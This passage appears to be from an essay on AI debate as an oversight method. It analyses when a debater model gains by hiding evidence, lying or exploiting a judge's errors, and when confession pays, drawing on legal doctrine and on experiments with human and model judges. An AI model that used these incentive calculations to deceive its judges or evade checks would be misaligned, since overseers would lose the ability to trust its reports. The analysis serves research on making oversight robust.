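A developer could also ask Alice herself whether she misled the judge and reward her for an accurate answer. Whether this works depends on how the admission affects the rest of her reward.

Suppose Alice has won a debate by hiding a failed test. After the verdict, the developer asks her to report any misconduct. An accurate report earns 1 point and an inaccurate one earns nothing, but the developer's checks catch only 10% of false denials. If she keeps her win whatever she says, she does better to confess even though the checks are weak, because admitting the omission earns her 1 point and denying it earns her 0.9 on average.

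If the admission cancels her win, denial earns her 1.9 points on average and confession still earns only 1. Confession would earn more only if the reward for an accurate report were more than ten times the reward for a win. Training a debater to admit misconduct is therefore much easier if the reward for the report is separate from the reward for the debate. Prosecutors do something similar when they give a witness immunity in exchange for testimony.

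A confession can be fairly easy to check. If Alice admits that test 23 failed and that she left it out, the developer can look at test 23. The developer needs to check confessions because a debater rewarded for every admission would start inventing misconduct.

The drawback is that Alice keeps the reward for a successful lie, so her report doesn't deter her from lying. The developer does learn from the report not to rely on that debate's answer, and the report can help estimate how often the judge misses lies. But if the developer then uses it to lower her debate reward, she has a reason to deny everything next time.

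An accurate report would be especially valuable when Alice has won with an obfuscated argument, because she could admit that she doesn't believe her conclusion. A search of her files might not reveal this. But the developer can check her admission only if it knows the right answer or has other evidence of what she believed. It could train her on questions with known answers and hope that she remains candid on the others. Training a neutral AI magistrate would require the same untested assumption.

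### Cheap copies and expensive judges

Enforcement in court is slow, and lawyers' fees make it expensive. In AI debate, saving a copy, repeating a test or searching a log takes only computing power. Michael and colleagues note that long debates are much more feasible with AI systems than with people in a courtroom.

Trusted human judgement doesn't get cheaper in the same way. In their experiment, 19 people produced 413 debates and consultancies between February and August 2023, and the project took nearly a year from the first pilots. Each person could judge only one question per story, because a judge who already knew part of the plot would depend less on the debaters. The judges' time wasn't always well spent either. The scoring rule deducted points for extra rounds, and the average judge of a debate between copies of GPT-4 would have scored better by putting both answers at 50% and stopping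 immediately.

Michael and colleagues therefore suggest training an AI judge on human decisions and using it to train the debaters. People would have to keep checking the AI judge on new subjects and as the debaters improved, because the debaters could otherwise learn to exploit its mistakes. The developer would have to decide how many debates people check.

Suppose people check a random sample drawn from 10,000 debates for lies. In the debates they check, they catch 90% of liars and wrongly accuse 5% of honest debaters. With the same chances of winning as before and a penalty of one win, they must check about 36% of the debates to make lying unprofitable. At 20 minutes per check, that takes about 1,200 hours. With a penalty of nine wins, they need to check only about 6%, which takes about 200 hours.

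The larger penalty does little extra harm to honest debaters on average. An honest debater that would normally win 80% of the time loses about 0.03 points per debate to false accusations in both cases, because fewer checks also produce fewer false accusations. The larger penalty did far more harm in the table because there the judge could wrongly accuse an honest debater in any debate. A heavy penalty is therefore a reasonable way to save human time when careful checks are reliable but time-consuming, but it is a bad way to compensate for checks that can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

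## Whether judges read missing evidence correctly

Adverse inference needs less checking than a system of penalties, because nobody has to find the missing record or prove that a debater lied about it. But it works only if the judge counts a debater's silence against them by about the right amount, and the judge can count it too much or too little.

A judge may be too suspicious of silence. Suppose half of all companies still have their maintenance logs, and the value of a log is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The formula for uncertain possession puts the value of silence at 0.41. A judge who wrongly believes that 99% of companies have their logs will put it at 0.09. Companies then show him every log worth more than 0.09, so he sees more evidence than a better-informed judge would. But about 92% of the companies that stay silent no longer have their logs. The true average log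 value for silent companies, counting lost logs, is 0.46, five times his estimate.

He may also be too trusting. Suppose every company has its log, and the judge gives a weight w to the naive view that silence means nothing, which would put its value at 0.5. He gives the remaining weight to the correct estimate. If he values silence at x, companies hide logs worth less than x, and the hidden logs are worth x/2 on average. His estimate is therefore

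x = w × ½ + (1 − w) × x/2

which gives x = w/(1 + w). With w = 0.25, he values silence at 0.2, while the hidden logs are worth only 0.1 on average. Any naivety at all makes him overvalue silence by a factor of two, and more naivety lets companies hide better and better logs.

### People in a disclosure game

Laboratory evidence suggests that people are too trusting when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) studied a simple game in which a sender with private information chose what to disclose and a receiver acted on it. Theory predicts that receivers will treat silence as bad news, so senders will reveal everything except the worst news. In the experiment, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what the senders had withheld.

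The senders seem to have known this. Their stated beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and closely matched how much they withheld. In the example of the twelve inspections, suppose the judge guesses five whenever a company stays silent. Every company with fewer than five inspections then does better by hiding its log. The silent companies average two inspections, and the judge's high guess has stopped the unravelling. A debater in training could learn to exploit such a judge without forming any view of his psychology, because hiding the log would earn more reward.

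Receivers also mostly acted on their stated beliefs, so their mistake seems to lie in what they thought silence meant. Better information about what silent parties hide might correct it. Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after every debate, but they point out that such feedback may not be available when people train or deploy AI debaters. A designer with tool logs could give a different kind of feedback by showing the judge the withheld record after the verdict. The judge would learn what Alice had hidden even if nobody knew the answer to the disputed question.

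The disclosure game also had no opponent to point out the silence. In a debate, Bob would urge the judge to be suspicious of Alice, which might correct a judge who trusts her too much or make the judge too suspicious.

### Jurors and the missing photograph

Many American judges worry that jurors will be too suspicious of a party that has lost evidence. *The Adverse Inference Instruction After Revised Rule 37(e)* (Scheindlin and Orr, 2014) cites a Texas Supreme Court warning that instructions about lost evidence can lead jurors to decide a case on the parties' conduct instead of its facts. Other courts feared that such an instruction would brand one party as a bad actor.

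Scheindlin (a federal judge) and Orr think these concerns are somewhat overblown, because jurors routinely compare conflicting accounts and decide what someone intended. But they want the judge to establish first that the party lost relevant evidence it had a duty to preserve. They also say jurors must not use the loss to punish a party that didn't intend to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

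The effect of an adverse inference instruction probably depends on its wording. Under the harshest version, jurors must accept certain facts as true. Under a milder one, they must presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, unless that party rebuts the presumption. Under the mildest, they may draw that inference but don't have to.

Scheindlin and Orr cite *Mali v. Federal Insurance Co.* as an example of the mildest kind. The owners of a barn sued their insurer after a fire. They said they had no photographs of the upper floor, but one of their own witnesses indicated that she had seen one. The judge told the jurors that the insurer had to prove that the photograph existed, that only the owners had it, and that they had not satisfactorily explained why they didn't produce it. If the insurer had proved all this, the jurors could infer that the photograph would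 have hurt the owners' case, and could decide how much weight to give that inference.

This instruction is a good guide to when silence matters. The conditions about existence and possession make it likely that the silent party has something to show, and the condition about explanations covers innocent reasons for not showing it. But the instruction gives no guidance on how much silence matters, so of two jurors who both follow it, one could lower their estimate by five percentage points and the other by fifty.

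Scheindlin and Orr also observe that a financial penalty punishes misconduct without distorting the evidence. In AI debate, a developer could deduct points from Alice for refusing a request and have the judge treat the refusal only as evidence about the answer.

Their confidence in jurors rests on legal argument and on other judges' opinions. Psychologists can test such opinions with mock juries. *Voices From an Empty Chair* (Webster, King and Kassin, 1991) used one to study how people react to absent witnesses. A mock jury can show whether an absence changes verdicts, but it can't easily show whether the change is the right size, because the case is usually a script and there is no fact about what the missing witness would have said. A disclosure game is less realistic, but the experimenter knows exactly what the sender withheld.

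### Judges who could not read the story

In the reading experiment by Michael and colleagues, an early test of debate, the correct answer and the hidden evidence were also known. Most readers who had seen the story for only 45 seconds got the questions wrong, while everyone with unlimited time got them right. The judges began with almost no opinion, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

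The judges' accuracy was 84% across 154 human debates and 74% across 96 human consultancies. Some questions were faulty or ambiguous, so Michael and colleagues estimated that even an ideal judge would have scored about 92.5%. If debate and consultancy were equally good, a gap this large between them would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The comparison was imperfectly controlled, since the consultancies began months after the debates and the mix of participants changed.

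Judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average in human debates, compared with 5.8% in human consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant has to quote a lot because the judge has no reason to trust him, whereas a debater's claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it. If they are right, the judges were already drawing inferences from silence, and this was fairly safe because both debaters had the whole text. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because judges in debates also heard actual refutations.

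The consultancies tested the other kind of silence, in which a single expert leaves out damaging evidence. Judges knew that the consultant had the story and might be defending the wrong answer, so they had good reason to be suspicious. Even so, dishonest human consultants deceived them 40% of the time, often because the judges failed to draw out the key evidence.

A theory about a single maintenance log doesn't cover all of the judges' difficulty, because in that case the judge knows that the log exists and can see that the company hasn't shown it. A story contains hundreds of sentences, and even an honest consultant leaves out 94% of it, so the judge can't treat omission alone as a sign of dishonesty. He has to guess which passage is missing and ask about it before a refusal or an evasive answer means much. The judges agreed that consultancies felt considerably harder than debates, because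 they couldn't tell whether a consultant was lying or hiding something relevant.

Silence misled judges in debates as well. In the debates they got wrong, the honest debater often missed important evidence (46%) or didn't respond to his opponent (21%). He had the story and a true answer, so his silence didn't mean his case was bad. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument that the honest debater had made. These categories overlap and the numbers are small. Judges got roughly 25 debates and 25 consultancies wrong, so the 46% is about 11 debates. Michael and colleagues analysed only the mistaken verdicts, so nobody knows how often an honest debater missed good evidence and still won.

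The judges were also overconfident when they were most certain. When they put at least 95% on an answer in a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. Below 90%, they tended to be too cautious in debates and too confident in consultancies. A notice that Alice had refused a request could therefore help a hesitant judge but make an already confident one more overconfident.

With GPT-4 arguing, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a significant difference. In consultancies, they were right more often when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that the dishonest consultant lied badly enough for judges to notice, while the honest consultant could never fully remove their doubts. GPT-4 also quoted only 169 characters of new text per round of consultancy, compared with 402 for human consultants,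 and often repeated earlier quotes. Some judges may have taken weak arguing as a sign that the answer was wrong. GPT-4 is an old model, so these figures are a poor guide to how current models would argue, but judges could make the same mistake whenever they misjudge a debater's skill.

### Judges who already trust the model

A judge outside the laboratory will often know which answer a model prefers and believe that the model is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in that position in *Confirmation bias*, telling participants that a model was correct most but not all of the time. The model was right on 75% of the questions, which covered medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language.

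In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, then questioned an early OpenAI chat model and revised their answers. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but participants would have done better by always accepting the model's answer. Questioning the model raised the odds they gave its answer even when it was wrong, by a factor of about 2.2, compared with about 4.5 when it was right.

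Reading both arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, but it did make people move less towards the model's answer. In an exploratory analysis, they were also more accurate when the model was wrong, which is when debate is supposed to help. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis in advance, so the result is only a promising lead.

In the second study, 106 freelancers checked a model's answers to a series of 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Half the freelancers also received a list of points to investigate, written by the same model. For the questions the model got wrong, experts judged that at least one point on the list was likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. People were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. In both groups, research made people more confident in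 the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

The results suggest how a judge might give too little weight to a party's refusal to produce evidence, though neither study involved such a refusal. Suppose a judge thinks Alice is 75% likely to be right, and her failure to produce a record should divide those odds by eight. He should then put her chances at 27%. If he is inclined to excuse her and divides the odds by only two, he puts her chances at 60% and still decides in her favour.

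### Language models as judges

When there are too many debates for people to read, a weaker model may have to judge them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a study from May 2026, tested whether debate helps such a judge label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong. The tasks were programming problems and abstract puzzles with answers that software could check. One model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a critic then chose whether to agree or disagree. The study compared this with consultancy, in which there was no critic.

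The researchers measured success with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones. Debate raised it in three of five pairings of debater and judge:

| Debater and judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
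| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less with a critic than without one. In a review of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had checked the answer for itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but only 16–31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as testimony. Because there were only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, the study can't show which condition matters more.

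In this study, a critic that agrees is most like an opponent that stays silent. The critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers, not by inventing objections to right ones. In the formula (1 − f)/(1 − r), f was therefore small but r was well below 1, so an objection was better evidence than the absence of one. The judges in the successful pairings scored within three points of their critics, so they probably adopted many of the critics' mistaken endorsements along with their sound objections.

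These judges could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. The debaters had no private files to withhold, so even a judge that checks answers carefully might misread a debater's refusal to disclose a file.

A designer can set a rule in advance for how the judge responds to missing support, instead of relying on the judge's intuition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a reviewer who accepts a model's claim only after enough checks have passed. He rejects it if a check fails or if he runs out of checks first, and he doesn't need to know why the support is missing.

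If a false claim would fail at least a tenth of all possible checks, it has less than a 5% chance of passing 29 random ones. But if an honest model's poor answers or the reviewer's own mistakes cause 2% of checks to fail, a true claim will pass all 29 only about 56% of the time. Zhang and colleagues make the same trade-off explicit in their proofs. They also ran simulations in which a second model played the reviewer, and accepted answers were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

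### A direct test of refusals

None of these experiments separates a judge's reaction to a refusal from the reason for the refusal. A direct test would show judges the same debate with and without a notice that one party had refused a request, and vary whether that party had the requested item.

For example, Alice claims that some software is safe, and half the programs in the experiment are safe. Bob asks for the result of a decisive test. The experimenters give Alice this result with probability p. She shows it if the software passed and withholds it if the software failed, and if she doesn't have it she can't show anything. A refusal is then certain when the software is unsafe and has probability 1 − p when it is safe. If the rest of the debate is evenly balanced, a judge who knows p should put the probability that the software is safe after a refusal at

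(1 − p)/(2 − p)

| Chance p that Alice has the result | Correct probability that the software is safe | Error of a judge who always answers 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20 points too low |
| 0.5 | 33% | 3 points too low |
| 0.9 | 9% | 21 points too high |
| 1 | 0% | 30 points too high |

The judge in the last column reacts to refusals but ignores whether Alice had anything to show. An experiment that used only p = 0.5 would make him look almost perfect. Real debaters might sometimes hide good results or reveal bad ones, so the experimenters should calculate the correct probability from how often debaters refused in each situation.

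The notice could follow the conditions in *Mali* by naming the item, stating what the software's records show about whether Alice had it, and giving her explanation. In some debates, the notice should report that she refused to produce something irrelevant, such as the programmer's holiday photographs. If the judge's estimate falls as much as it does for a missing test result, he is punishing Alice for being uncooperative, as the Texas court feared.

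People and language models should both serve as judges, since debate has helped them to different degrees. A human judge can read only one version of each debate, because they would recognise the next, but a language model can judge every version if a fresh copy reads each one. Some judges should learn after each verdict what the withheld result was. This would test whether feedback makes them more sceptical when Alice had the result without making them harsher when she didn't.

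The size of any error would matter for training as well as accuracy. A judge who moves from 50% to 30% after every refusal gives Bob a reason to request results that he knows Alice doesn't have, since each request hurts her and carries no penalty for him. The same judge lets Alice keep a 30% chance when she is certainly hiding a failed test, so she also has a reason to play dishonestly.
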